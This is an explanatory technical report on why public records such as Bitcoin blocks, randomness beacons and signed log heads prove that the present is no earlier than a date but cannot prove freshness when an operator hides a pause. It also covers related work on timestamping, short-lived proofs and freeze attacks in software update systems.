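# Why public records prove a minimum date but not freshness when an operator conceals a pause

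## Two different claims about the date, and the records that bear on them

A photograph of a hostage holding the day's newspaper is the familiar example of dating something by public information. Nobody could have known the headlines before the paper went to press, so the photograph is no older than the paper. But someone may be looking at it years later. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) uses the same example to explain that showing data came after some moment, which takes only a piece of unguessable news, is easier than showing it came before.

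A computer program faces a version of this problem when it has to work out the date using only the messages it receives. Here, the *agent* is the program, device or AI system trying to determine the time, and the *operator* is whoever runs the agent and controls what it receives and when it runs. A *concealed pause* occurs when the operator stops the agent for a while and then arranges its inputs so that no time seems to have passed. As a defense, the agent can use *public records*, which are dated items that anyone can check and nobody could have produced before their date.

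Let *now* be the true time at which the agent is reading, and let T be the date of the newest record it has seen. Two claims about the present are then easy to confuse:

- *Lateness*: T ≤ now. The present is at least as late as the record.
- *Freshness*: now ≤ T + d, for some tolerance d such as ten minutes or a day. The present is not much later than the record.

The *lag* is the time from T to *now*. Lateness means the lag is at least zero, and freshness means it is at most d. To know today's date, an agent needs both.

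### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) concluded in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a document must exist before its hash, because nobody can make up a document to fit an existing hash.

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A nonce is an unpredictable number generated for one use. An agent can send a nonce to an outside party and ask for it back, signed and dated. The section "What an answer to a fresh question proves" covers this exchange.

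### How the three kinds of record are made

Bitcoin's ledger grows in blocks. *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (Szalachowski, 2018) describes how participants called miners collect transactions and summarise them in a short header, which also holds the hash of the previous header and a timestamp. Miners then alter the header until its hash falls below a target, which is adjusted so that the whole network needs about ten minutes on average. *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) put the network's rate at 1,038.6 exahashes a second in late November 2026, so ten minutes of work comes to roughly 6 × 10²³ attempts. A block hash is protected by the computation needed to find it, not by a signature. Nobody can know the hash beforehand because it depends on the previous block, on transactions still to come and on luck.

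Luck also makes blocks arrive irregularly. BTC Mining Markets measured an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds between blocks from 14 to 27 November, and 11 minutes 1 second in roughly the two weeks before. Individual gaps vary far more than these averages. If the attempts are independent, a gap of over an hour should occur about once every three days.

The date on a block is imprecise because the miner sets it. Other computers on the network accept a block if its time is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks and less than two hours ahead of their own estimate of the time. Szalachowski says the resulting times are accurate to within hours, and successive headers need not be in chronological order. In the discussion that followed Axel's *Future-proofing qubes-secpack* (2017), Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, estimated that a miner with a negligible share of the computing power could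 backdate a block by an hour or so at no cost, that miners with half of it could plausibly manage several hours, and that all miners acting together could manage days. His rule of thumb was to trust a block's time to within about a day.

For lateness, a forward-dated header is the more harmful error because it can make the claim T ≤ now false. A backdated header only makes T earlier than it might have been, so the claim is weaker but still true. The two-hour rule limits how far ahead a header can be dated, though Todd expected enforcement to break down if miners began forward-dating their blocks. An agent that subtracts two hours from the header time, or a day if it is cautious, has a reasonable lower bound.

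A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes random numbers on a timetable, keeps much better time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Each output combines bits from at least two independent hardware generators, carries a number and a timestamp, includes the previous output, and ends with the beacon's signature. Outsiders cannot know the numbers early because the generators produce them less than two minutes before release. The beacon must never release an output before its timestamp, and it must skip the output if it is running more than 15 seconds late.

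Kelsey and colleagues call these rules "promises" because outsiders generally cannot verify them. A dishonest operator could compute a year of outputs in advance and give them to a friend. Their partial remedy is for the beacon to occasionally include an outside value that nobody could have known beforehand, so that nobody could have computed later outputs before that value appeared. The drand network addresses the same risk by splitting the work among many organisations, so that no single one should be able to predict or bias the result. drand (2023) announced a faster service, quicknet, which produces an output every three seconds. Anyone can work out which message the network will sign in a future round, but not the signature.

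The signed tree head comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines it in *Certificate Transparency*. A log builds a Merkle tree by hashing its entries, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry. To produce a signed tree head, the log signs the root together with the number of entries and the current time. A working-group draft by Laurie explains that the tree also lets anyone check that each state of the log contains every earlier one.

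Nobody can compute next week's root today, since it depends on certificates that websites have yet to request. If no certificates arrive, however, the root does not change, and the log's signature is an outsider's only evidence of the date. The date's accuracy depends on the log's clock and its operator's honesty. Logs also have no universal schedule for signing tree heads. A log must take in each new certificate within a set period, the maximum merge delay. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion of the rule, interprets this as requiring at least a signed tree head that covers the certificate. Some designs are stricter, such as *witness timestamp verification* (2021), a proposal for the Sigsum log system, which set a five-minute interval and told the independent witnesses who add their signatures to refuse any tree head older than that.

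### What the operator can and cannot do

The operator chooses every message that reaches the agent, along with its order and timing. The operator also controls the agent's storage and decides when the agent runs. Anyone who runs a program on their own computer has these powers. Genuine records are also easy to get, since they are public and the NIST design requires a beacon to keep all its past outputs available.

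The operator cannot forge a signature, find two inputs with the same hash, predict a beacon's next output or produce Bitcoin blocks at will. The agent starts with the correct public keys and the correct rules for checking records. The beacons and logs give correct dates, and enough miners are honest to keep header times within the limits above. These assumptions favour the agent, so if it still cannot establish freshness, better cryptography will not help.

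### Dating a document and dating the present

Most of the literature on timestamps is about documents, which can be given both an earliest and a latest possible date. Bayer and colleagues described a method for each. To show that a document was made after a given moment, its maker includes a report of events that nobody could have predicted. To show that it was made before a given moment, its maker uses the document to cause an event that other people can observe. A newspaper can serve either purpose. If a hostage holds up the front page in a photograph, the photograph was taken after that page was printed. If the photographer publishes the photograph's hash in the classified advertisements, it was taken before that issue was printed.

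Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had already combined the two. They wanted a timestamping service that could not cheat even if it tried. When the *n*th client sends in a hash yₙ, the service signs a certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ is the client's number, H is a hash function and Lₙ is linking information copied from the previous certificate. The service cannot postdate a certificate, because it would need the requests that come just before the later time, and it has not received them yet. It cannot backdate one, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to contain the new hash. The only fraud left is to fabricate a whole chain of certificates, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious checker.

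Haber and Stornetta noted that the scheme dates the stamping of a document, not its creation. If a document may have existed for some time before it was stamped, the stamp shows only that it existed by then. The earliest and latest dates for the stamping also apply to the document's creation only when stamping is part of making the document. Their example was a telephone exchange that cannot connect a call without linking information from the previous call.

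In November 2013, in a cryptography mailing list thread about NIST's beacon, Warren Kumari asked whether there was a clever way to make a "latest" timestamp, which seemed to him a much harder problem than the usual one. Gutmann (2013), in *NIST Randomness Beacon*, suggested photographing a kidnap victim on top of the World Trade Center, since the picture could not date from after 11 September 2001. More generally, he suggested photographing the victim by some well-documented object and then destroying the object. Leichter (2013) thought this needlessly complicated. He argued that the destruction matters only because many people observe it and can agree on its date, and that publishing a document's hash before midnight achieves the same thing. He recalled a "digital notary" that had combined its customers' hashes into a tree and printed the root in the *New York Times* once a day.

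Both answers are correct, but neither helps an agent find out the present date. The tower's demolition sets a latest date for when the photograph was taken, but not for when someone takes it out of a file and looks at it.

The Qubes proposal is a good place to see how easily the two questions merge. Qubes is a security-focused operating system whose developers publish regular signed statements, called canaries, to indicate that nobody has compromised them. Axel suggested giving each canary a "proof of freshness", meaning recent Bitcoin block hashes inside the text, and a "proof of existence", meaning a hash of the signed canary in a later Bitcoin transaction. The argument needs two axioms: if X depends on Y then Y came before X, and "before" is transitive. They give a single chain:

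timestamp A < block hash < canary < signature < transaction < timestamp B.

So the canary and its signature fall between A and B. Todd supported the idea but noted that a block hash in a signed message dates only the signature, because a forger with an old text and a working key can sign the text again today. Todd (2013), in *32 vs 64-bit timestamp fields*, had made the same point about his own email, which carried the hash of a recent block. The hash showed that he signed the email after that block, but not when he wrote it. By 2017 he had considered adding such proofs to his timestamping software but had held off, mainly because what they prove "is easily misunderstood".

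Sources use "freshness" in different senses. Axel's "proof of freshness" supports what this report calls lateness. Szalachowski uses "weak freshness" for the order of events and "strong freshness" for their accurate time, and Kelsey and colleagues use the word for random bits generated shortly before release. None of these puts an upper bound on the reader's present. In Szalachowski's protocol, a timestamping authority signs one block's header, a hash of the signed reply goes into the next block, and the authority then signs that block's header too. The second block must have appeared between the two signed times, which are about ten minutes apart if all goes well. Anyone can check this evidence a decade later, and it will still be correct about the block.

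Like the photographer, an agent that reads a record gets the lower bound because the reading depends on the record and so comes after it. The other method would require an event that depends on the moment of reading, and such an event can happen only after that moment has passed. The full argument is in "Why a saved record is as convincing as a new one".

### An agent stopped for 72 hours

In the example used throughout, an operator stops an agent at noon on 1 March and restarts it 72 hours later, at noon on 4 March. During the pause, about 432 Bitcoin blocks appear if there is one every ten minutes, or about 465 or 392 at the two average rates from November 2026. In the same period, NIST's beacon issues 4,320 outputs, quicknet issues 86,400, and a log that signs every five minutes produces 864 tree heads.

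Suppose the agent reads the beacon output for noon on 1 March and is then paused. When it resumes at noon on 4 March, the operator first gives it the output for 12:01 on 1 March. The output is genuine and its signature is valid. Lateness holds with T at 12:01 on 1 March, but freshness fails for any tolerance the agent is likely to choose, because the lag is 71 hours and 59 minutes.

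## Why a saved record is as convincing as a new one

More careful checking would not help the agent that reads the 12:01 output three days late, because an honest operator would have shown it the same output on 1 March and the output has not changed since.

### The containment argument

Let M(t) be the set of all public messages that exist at time t, including every block, beacon output and signed tree head published so far. People can store messages, so a message that exists at one time still exists later. If s is earlier than t, then

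M(s) ⊆ M(t).

Suppose the agent has a test for freshness. The test takes the records that the operator has delivered, the newest of them dated T, and accepts or rejects the claim that now ≤ T + d. A useful test would accept when an honest operator delivers up-to-date records and reject when more than d has passed since T. No test can do both:

1. At time s, an honest operator would deliver a list of records R, and the test would accept. Every record in R belongs to M(s).
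2. A concealing operator saves R, stops the agent before it has seen R, and restarts it at a time t later than T + d.
3. Since M(s) is contained in M(t), the operator still has every record in R and can deliver them in the same order.
4. The agent did not run during the pause, so its memory is the same as it was at time s. The test has the same inputs and gives the same result, which is now wrong.

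If the test involves random choices, it accepts with the same probability on both occasions. A test that never accepts a stale record must therefore reject fresh ones too. A larger tolerance d only means the operator has to wait longer. Consulting more sources does not help either. If NIST's beacon, Bitcoin and a hundred logs all show a time just after noon on 1 March, the operator may have saved all of them at that moment.

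The agent may also ask for particular records, such as the block at a given height, and the operator can answer as an honest one would have at time s. The argument does not cover requests that require an outsider to create something new, because M(s) contains no signature on a nonce that the agent has yet to generate. "What an answer to a fresh question proves" covers that case. Step 4 also assumes that nothing inside the agent kept running during the pause.

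The closest published version of this argument is in *Non-Interactive Timestamping in the Bounded Storage Model* (Moran, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2008), a paper on whether someone can timestamp a document without sending anything to anyone at the time. Suppose a cheat first learns of a document in June and wants to claim to have stamped it in March. An honest person who stamped it in March would have sent nothing before June, so the cheat can carry out the March procedure in June and present the same result. Giving the honest person a secret key doesn't prevent this, because that same person could later become the cheat. Messages from the verifier in March don't help either if the honest person sends nothing back, because the cheat has everything the honest person received.

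Public records pass only from the outside world to the operator. By 4 March, an operator concealing a pause has everything that an honest operator had on 1 March.

### Messages too long to save

Moran and colleagues pointed out that the cheat must have kept all the information that the honest person had. They designed a scheme for a setting where this is impossible, because a trusted party broadcasts a random string of R bits that is too long for anyone to store whole. The document determines which positions in the string its owner must save. Someone who learns of the document after the broadcast no longer has the bits it calls for. The verifier saves the bits at a random set of positions and later checks them against the owner's where the two sets overlap. In the simplest version, the owner and the verifier each store roughly √R bits, and the scheme is secure against cheats who can store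 a constant fraction of R.

Guan and Zhandry, in *Disappearing Cryptography in the Bounded Storage Model*, applied the idea to replay. They describe a command center that broadcasts signed instructions to simple devices that cannot keep long-term records or send messages. An attacker can record an instruction and send it again later, and a device with no memory cannot tell the copy from the original. (An agent with a memory can reject a record it has seen before, but the operator in the 12:01 example saved the output without showing it to the agent.) Their solution is a signature too long for anyone to store, which the device checks piece by piece as it arrives. A date signed this way would give the agent an upper bound on the present, because the operator could not have kept the signature for later.

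The difficulty is that a signature too long for one 10-terabyte disk would take about 22 hours to receive at a gigabit per second, and the operator could buy a second disk. The cryptography is also unfinished. The construction relies on a way of scrambling a program as it streams. Guan and Zhandry offered two candidates for this but left a provably secure scheme as an open problem. Existing public records are far smaller. NIST's beacon issues 4,320 outputs in 72 hours, and their random bits total 276,480 bytes.

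### Why the lower bound holds

The containment runs in only one direction because M(t) includes records that are not in M(s). To make the agent think the present is later than it is, an operator would need one of those records before it exists.

*Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) describes a beacon that generates a random string r at time t, publishes only its hash, and then publishes r itself a few seconds later. An agent that has the hash can check any value the operator offers as r. To pass this check before r is published, the operator has to guess r or find another string with the same hash. Bennett suggested strings of 128 or 256 bits. With 256 bits, a single guess at r has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An operator who made a billion billion guesses every second for a billion years would have about one chance in 4 × 10⁴² of finding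 it.

With an ordinary signed beacon, the agent has no earlier hash to compare against, so it relies on the signature. An operator who invented a string of random bits for a future date would also have to forge the signature on it.

Bitcoin is weaker in this respect because anyone can try to make a block. Although a block hash is 256 bits long, Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder (2015) calculated in *On Bitcoin as a public randomness source* that each block then supplied at least 68 bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard a value is to guess. With 68 bits, the best guess has at most one chance in 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, of being right. Mining has become much harder since. At the rate given earlier for November 2026, a block takes about 6 × 10²³ attempts, or about 2⁷⁹. A machine making 10¹⁴ attempts a second would need about 200 years on average to produce one. Bonneau and colleagues also showed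 that any attack on Bitcoin as a source of randomness would be an attack on Bitcoin itself, which let them put a bound on its cost in money.

All this assumes that nobody leaks a beacon's outputs early. Bennett proposed guarding against leaks by combining several independent beacons, so that the result is unpredictable if at least one is honest. Leichter (2014), in *Best internet crypto clock*, made the same proposal and suggested NIST, the NSA, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Russian and Chinese governments as possible contributors. These parties are unlikely to collude, and a forger would need leaks from every beacon the agent had chosen.

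Agents can obtain a lower bound from computation as well. Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner, in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*, used functions that take a long series of steps to compute but are quick to check. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up the work. Someone who starts the computation when a record appears can later prove that the record has reached a certain age. If a cheat's hardware is at most α times faster than normal, a proof of age A means that the record is at least A/α old. For a record dated T, this gives

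now ≥ T + A/α.

The agent learns that some time has passed since T, but has no upper bound on how much. Landerreche and colleagues say that their scheme does not stop someone from passing a record off as younger than it is. An operator who has a proof of three days' work can withhold it and deliver one of a minute's work instead.

### The cost of each deception

An operator can make the present look earlier than it is by saving public records and presenting them later. Even for a pause of a whole year, the random bits from NIST's beacon take up only about 34 megabytes. Making the present look later than it is would require forging a signature, guessing a random string or out-computing a large share of the Bitcoin network.

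The operator needs almost no extra records to extend the pause, but would have to forge one to make the agent's estimate even a minute later than the true time. Hiding the pause becomes harder once the agent can see more than a few public records, because the operator then has to make everything else look equally old ("How hard it is to keep an AI agent in an old world").

### What the agent should believe

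The argument can also be expressed in probabilities. Suppose that before reading the next record, the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that no pause has occurred, a 5% chance of an open pause and a 5% chance of a concealed one. In an open pause, the operator stops the agent for 72 hours and does not hide it, so the first record after the pause is dated 72 hours later than the last one before it.

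The agent then receives a beacon output that directly follows the last one it saw. It can verify this because each output includes the previous one. The table shows how its beliefs should change.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of this record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 90% | 1 | 94.7% |
| Open pause | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Concealed pause | 5% | 1 | 5.3% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concealed pause is now

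0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 5/95 ≈ 5.3%.

The record has ruled out an open pause, so the total chance of a pause has fallen from 10% to 5.3%, but the chance of a concealed pause has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. No pause is still 18 times as likely as a concealed pause, just as it was before the agent read the record. Later records don't change that ratio, so even if the operator delivers all 4,320 saved outputs in order, the agent should still put the chance of a concealed pause at 5.3%.

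To lower this figure, the agent needs evidence a concealing operator might fail to imitate. Public records alone can't provide it, because copying them exactly takes no skill. Suppose the agent has made checks that would by now have exposed half of all concealed pauses, and has found nothing. The chance of a concealed pause is then 2.5/92.5, or about 2.7%.

The same record is excellent evidence against accidental delay, because a server crash or network failure does not cause the agent to receive old records afterwards. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 10% chance to an accidental pause, 0.1% to a concealed one and 89.9% to neither. A record that directly follows the last one reduces the total chance of a pause from 10.1% to 0.1/90, or about 0.11%. Checking for a gap in the records is therefore a sensible precaution for most programs, whose operators have no reason to deceive them.

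An accident can briefly look like a concealed pause if messages pile up in a queue while the agent is down. The agent would then first read the output for 12:01 on 1 March. But since nobody is withholding later outputs, it can read to the end of the queue and reach the output for noon on 4 March.

### Reading a ledger and writing to it

Cryptographers have studied the same asymmetry in the dating of signatures. *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues, 2020) analyzes it formally using a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. *Postdating* a document or signature means claiming that it was created later than it really was, and *backdating* means claiming that it was created earlier.

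To prevent postdating, the signer signs the message together with the latest value of a beacon. A signature dated next week would have to contain next week's value, which the signer does not have yet. The signer and the verifier only need to read the ledger, which is free.

Abadi and colleagues derive the beacon from the ledger itself. They assume that honest miners produce at least μ of any ℓ consecutive blocks, and they hash the latest ℓ − μ + 1 blocks together, so that at least one of them is honest. The beacon is not perfectly unpredictable, however. Dishonest miners may have prepared up to ℓ − μ blocks in advance, and an honest reader's copy of the ledger may be up to w blocks behind. If blocks are never more than m apart in time, an adversary can know the beacon's value ahead of an honest reader by as much as

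δ = (ℓ − μ + w) × m.

Suppose that at least one of any four consecutive blocks is honest, that copies of the ledger differ by at most one block, and that blocks come no more than an hour apart. Then δ is four hours. An agent that uses such a beacon should claim only that now ≥ T − δ, which is still a lower bound but a less precise one.

If signers only have to read the ledger, a dishonest one can still backdate a signature. The signer knows the ledger's entire history and can "pretend the ledger is in a past state" by signing an old beacon value. To prevent this, Abadi and colleagues require the signer to write to the ledger. The signer puts the signature in a transaction, and verifiers accept its date only if the signature appears in a block within a set delay. A signature made today cannot get into a block from last month. Unlike reading, writing costs the signer a transaction fee.

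Writing to the ledger does not prevent postdating, even though the block has a date of its own. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a bank that issues Alice an electronic checkbook and wants to stop her from writing postdated checks. In March, Alice could sign a check dated June and give it to a second bank as collateral for a loan. In June, Alice or the second bank could post it to the ledger, which would show a June check in a June block even though Alice had been using it since March. If the signature must contain a beacon value from June, she cannot sign the check in March. Using both the beacon and the ledger places the signature between two dates, apart from the small errors already described.

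Bennett had described the same division for video recordings that someone might want to fake. His "past time bracket" brings in information from outside the distrusted party's control, and his "future time bracket" sends information outside that party's control.

The operator of the paused agent is like a signer who only reads the ledger, and the event to be dated is the agent's reading. By delivering the 12:01 output on 4 March, the operator backdates that reading by almost three days. The operator has no reason to write to the ledger, since a new entry would appear in a block with the true date.

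The agent corresponds to the verifier in the model of Abadi and colleagues, but it lacks the clock that all parties in the model share and the guarantee that an adversary can hide only the most recent few blocks. The verifier uses the clock to record the length of the ledger at each moment. When someone presents a signature stored in a particular block, the verifier looks up when its own copy of the ledger first reached that block. The proofs establish when someone made a signature, for a verifier that already knows the current time, and the scheme still works if clocks are wrong by a limited, known amount. After a concealed pause, however, the agent's clock may be 72 hours slow, and the operator may be hiding some 432 blocks.

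The agent could generate a nonce, ask the operator to post it to the ledger, and wait for a block that contains it. That block must come after the nonce, so its date is the latest time the agent could have generated the nonce, within the error of block times. But the operator can post the nonce promptly, pause the agent, and deliver the block three days later. The block's date does not show how long the operator kept it. Ekiden, a system that combines a blockchain with protected areas of a processor, uses nonces in a related way, described in "What an answer to a fresh question proves".

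### Photographs of things that no longer exist

The containment argument depends on old messages remaining as convincing as new ones. An obvious response is to look for evidence that becomes less convincing as it ages.

One candidate is the "physical one-way function" that Gutmann suggested, in which someone photographs an object and then destroys it. Suppose someone demolishes a famous statue on 2 March. The agent could, in principle, have stood in front of it before that date, but cannot afterwards. The rule for messages does not hold for physical objects, because a statue that exists at time s may be gone by time t.

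The rule does apply to a photograph of the statue, because the operator can take one on 1 March and show it to the agent on 4 March. The operator can also record a video and later present it as live.

The agent must also know that the demolition happened, which depends on the public observations that Leichter's reply to Gutmann pointed to. These reach the agent as records dated 2 March or later, and an operator concealing a pause withholds them. If the agent had read in February that the demolition was planned for 2 March, it could conclude that the photograph was taken before then, provided the demolition went ahead as planned, but it would still need today's date to work out how old the photograph is.

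An agent that inspected the statue in person would examine the object, not a stored message. A program that receives all its inputs from its operator cannot do this.

### Proofs that anyone can forge after a delay

In *Short-lived zero-knowledge proofs and signatures*, Arun, Bonneau and Clark designed digital evidence that stops being convincing after a set time. They were concerned that ordinary signatures stay convincing for too long. For example, mail servers sign outgoing email so that the recipient's server can detect forgeries, which takes minutes, but the same signatures can confirm years later that stolen emails are genuine.

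Their proofs use the kind of slow function described above, and work as follows:

1. A beacon publishes an unpredictable value b at time T₀.
2. The prover produces a proof that either a statement x is true or someone has computed the slow function on b. The proof does not reveal which.
3. The slow function takes at least time t to compute, and nobody can start before T₀. A reader who sees the proof before T₀ + t can conclude that x is true.
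4. After that, anyone could have finished the computation and used it to forge a proof of x, so the proof is no longer convincing.

The proof does not change at T₀ + t. The checking procedure takes the statement, the proof, the beacon value and some fixed public parameters, but not the current time. It accepts both genuine proofs and forgeries, however old they are. The reader has to compare the time with T₀ + t separately.

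Arun and colleagues show this in their main voting example. A voting machine prints a receipt with the time, the voter's choice, an encrypted ballot and a proof that the ballot matches the choice. The proof is good for 60 seconds, which they consider reasonable if the voter's clock and the beacon agree to within one second. The voter checks the printed time against a clock. Two minutes later, the machine prints forged receipts for all the other candidates, so the voter cannot use the real one to prove to anyone else how they voted. Arun and colleagues note that the proof stays convincing if someone reliably timestamps it within the 60 seconds.

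An agent that has just come out of a concealed pause has no such clock. If the agent believes it is 12:01 on 1 March and the operator gives it a proof made at that time, the agent will accept the proof.

In this situation, a short-lived proof is worse than an ordinary signature. With ordinary signatures, the operator can replay only statements that someone really signed, but a long pause also gives the operator time to forge a short-lived proof of something false. If the proof lasts 60 seconds, a 72-hour pause is 4,320 times as long as the delay meant to prevent forgery, so the operator can compute the slow function even on hardware much slower than the designers assumed. In some versions, one computation lets the operator forge proofs of any number of statements for the same beacon value.

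Later designs give more control over when a signature is valid but keep the same requirement. *Tight Short-Lived Signatures* (2023) brings the time needed for a forgery closer to the intended minimum, and *A Time-Bound NFT Rights Protocol from Time Interval Signatures* (2026) adds a start time to the end time. *A Time-Bound Signature Scheme for Blockchains* (2025) instead gives a signature an explicit expiry date, which the verifier compares with the current time ("Expiry dates and version numbers").

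*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes an internet broadcast protocol and states its need for a clock as a formal assumption. The sender divides time into short intervals and assigns a secret key to each. It uses the current key to compute an authentication tag for every packet, then publishes that key a few intervals later. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to forge packets for its interval. When a packet arrives, the receiver must therefore check whether the sender could already have published the key. This requires an upper bound on the time shown by the sender's clock, which the receiver gets by exchanging messages with the sender at the start and adding an allowance for clock drift. If the key might already be public, the receiver discards the packet because it cannot tell a late packet from a forged one.

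Suppose an agent using TESLA is stopped for 72 hours along with its clock. Its upper bound on the sender's time is then 72 hours too low. By the time the agent resumes, the operator can have collected every key published during the pause and can forge packets for any of the intervals those keys cover. The agent will think these packets arrived before their keys were published, and the packets will pass verification when the operator delivers the genuine keys.

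## Expiry dates and version numbers

An agent cannot recognise a stale record from its contents, but the publisher could help by numbering its records or giving each one an expiry date. Software update systems use both methods, because an attacker who hides a security fix can keep exploiting the weakness it repairs. The updating program, or client, is in the agent's position, and whoever controls its network connection has part of the operator's power.

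### Rollback and freeze attacks

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, distinguishes two ways of keeping a client out of date. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker offers software older than what the client already knows is available. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated information, so the client never learns of anything newer.

A version number stops the first attack because the client remembers the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. Suppose it has accepted version 8, and the publisher has since released 9 and 10. The client will refuse version 7 but accept version 8 again, so an attacker can still hide the newer releases. The client can't insist on a higher number every time, because when nothing new has been released, the correct response is the version it already has.

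NIST's beacon publishes on a timetable, so an agent reading it can require a new number each time. An operator can still conceal a pause by delivering saved outputs in order, because each one meets that requirement.

In a draft advisory, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommends that update metadata include "an expiry time, timestamp, version number, or monotonic sequence number" to protect devices from replay and freeze attacks. A version number alone would satisfy that wording but would not stop a freeze attack. The advisory's example, a thermostat, is safer because its updates carry a timestamp, an expiry time and a rollback counter.

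### The short-lived timestamp file

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) introduced The Update Framework in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. They found that existing systems either protected the timeliness of updates with an authenticated connection to the server or didn't protect it at all. None protected it with signed files, which a client can check wherever it downloads them from.

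Their solution was a small timestamp file that identifies the latest snapshot file, which lists the current versions of the other metadata. An automated process frequently signs a new timestamp file, even when no software has changed, and each one expires soon afterwards. If the client has no unexpired file, either something has failed or someone is interfering. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a software-signing project, calls these files "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the design, since they address "a pretty narrow threat model".

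In the current specification, the client proceeds as follows:

1. It records the time at which the update begins and uses that time for every later check, so that a file cannot expire halfway through.
2. It updates its root file, which lists the trusted keys, one version at a time, and checks that the last one has not expired.
3. It downloads the timestamp file and verifies the signatures.
4. It compares the file's version number with that of the timestamp file it already trusts. A lower number is a possible rollback attack. An equal number is normal, and the client ends the update without an error.
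5. If the number is higher, it checks that the expiry date is later than the time recorded in step 1. If not, it reports a possible freeze attack.
6. It makes similar checks on the remaining metadata.

Read literally, this order lets an attacker end the update at step 4, before the expiry check, by resending the file the client already has. To notice the freeze, the client must also check the expiry date of its stored file. The specification does require clients to detect when they cannot update.

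Publishers cannot make the expiry period as short as they like. Samuel and colleagues point out that if the servers distributing copies synchronise once a day, the timestamp file must last at least one to two days. They suggest that a root file can reasonably last several years, partly because signing it often would expose its keys. Someone who steals the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamp files and so prolong the freeze until one of the other metadata files expires.

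### What an expiry date asks of the client

Let a publisher sign a record at time T and have it expire at T + V. The client's check is then

now < T + V,

which is essentially the freshness claim from the first section, with the publisher choosing the tolerance. The client still has to supply the value of *now*. An expiry date therefore turns the question "Is this record old?" into "What time is it?", which is what the agent was trying to find out from the record.

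If the agent's clock is slow by s, the agent will accept a record signed at time T and valid for a period V until T + V + s. Suppose the publisher signs a one-day timestamp file at noon on 1 March, and the operator immediately stops the agent and its clock for 72 hours. When the agent resumes at noon on 4 March, the file expired 48 hours ago, but the agent calculates that it has 24 hours left. Shortening V to a minute would not help, because the operator controls s.

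Samuel and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who can change a system's time may be able to carry out freeze attacks, because the client can no longer detect expiry. The specification still lists "bogus clocks" among its open questions and suggests that applications may need a setting for users whose clocks are known to be wrong.

### Uptane's rules for car computers

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to vehicles, which may be offline for long periods and contain many small computers, some without a secure clock. The Uptane standard requires manufacturers to give each computer the current time, or a secure statement of a recent time, when they make or install the computer. One computer, the Primary, later gets the time from a secure source and should pass it to the others.

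According to Uptane's deployment guide, a computer whose clock is too far ahead treats valid metadata as expired and cannot update. If the clock is too far behind, an attacker can freeze the computer's metadata or replay old metadata to it. The guide therefore says that a computer must receive a fairly recent time as soon as someone switches it on or restores its factory settings. It also advises against using GPS as a secure time source, because attackers commonly forge the civilian signals.

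The standard lets a computer compare expiry dates with either the current time or the "latest securely attested time". The second option is only a lower bound on the current time. If a computer using it last verified the time at noon on 1 March, then on 4 March it will still accept correctly signed metadata that expired at 1 p.m. on 1 March.

Uptane also considers an attacker who has stolen the time source's signing key and can make expired metadata appear current. This attacker can freeze updates by holding the clock still but cannot roll them back, because the computer refuses any time earlier than its previous update. The computer applies the same rule to version numbers, with the same limitation.

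The protection is weaker when the manufacturer replaces the time source's key. The computer then resets the clock it uses for expiry checks to zero, or to another time certainly not in the future. Until the next update cycle, an expiry check may reject almost nothing. Uptane relies on outside time sources to correct the clock, and some of these can respond to a nonce ("What an answer to a fresh question proves").

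### A device that knows only its build date

Devices running Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, can use a lower bound in place of the current time. Until a device gets the time from a network or a hardware clock, it reports a *backstop time*, the approximate date its base software was built. The present must be later than the backstop because the software can't run before it exists, but the backstop may be several months old.

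Fuchsia's *RFC-0134* (2021), an accepted design proposal, describes two problems with using the build date as the current time when checking an update server's certificate. A certificate issued after the build date appears not to be valid yet, so the update fails, and a device that also cannot synchronise its clock may never update again. A certificate that has expired since the build date still appears valid, and an attacker may be able to use it to serve updates.

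The proposal solves the first problem and accepts the second. The device always checks certificates against the backstop, even after it learns the time. If a certificate appears not yet valid, the device checks it again using a time within its validity period. It therefore rejects only certificates that had expired by the build date.

For a device with a lower bound L, and a certificate valid from S to E, the possible conclusions are:

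- If E < L, the certificate has expired.
- If E ≥ L, the certificate may or may not have expired.
- If S > L, and the issuer does not date certificates ahead, the present is at least S, so the device can raise its lower bound.

An expiry date combined with a lower bound can prove that something is too old, but never that it is still current.

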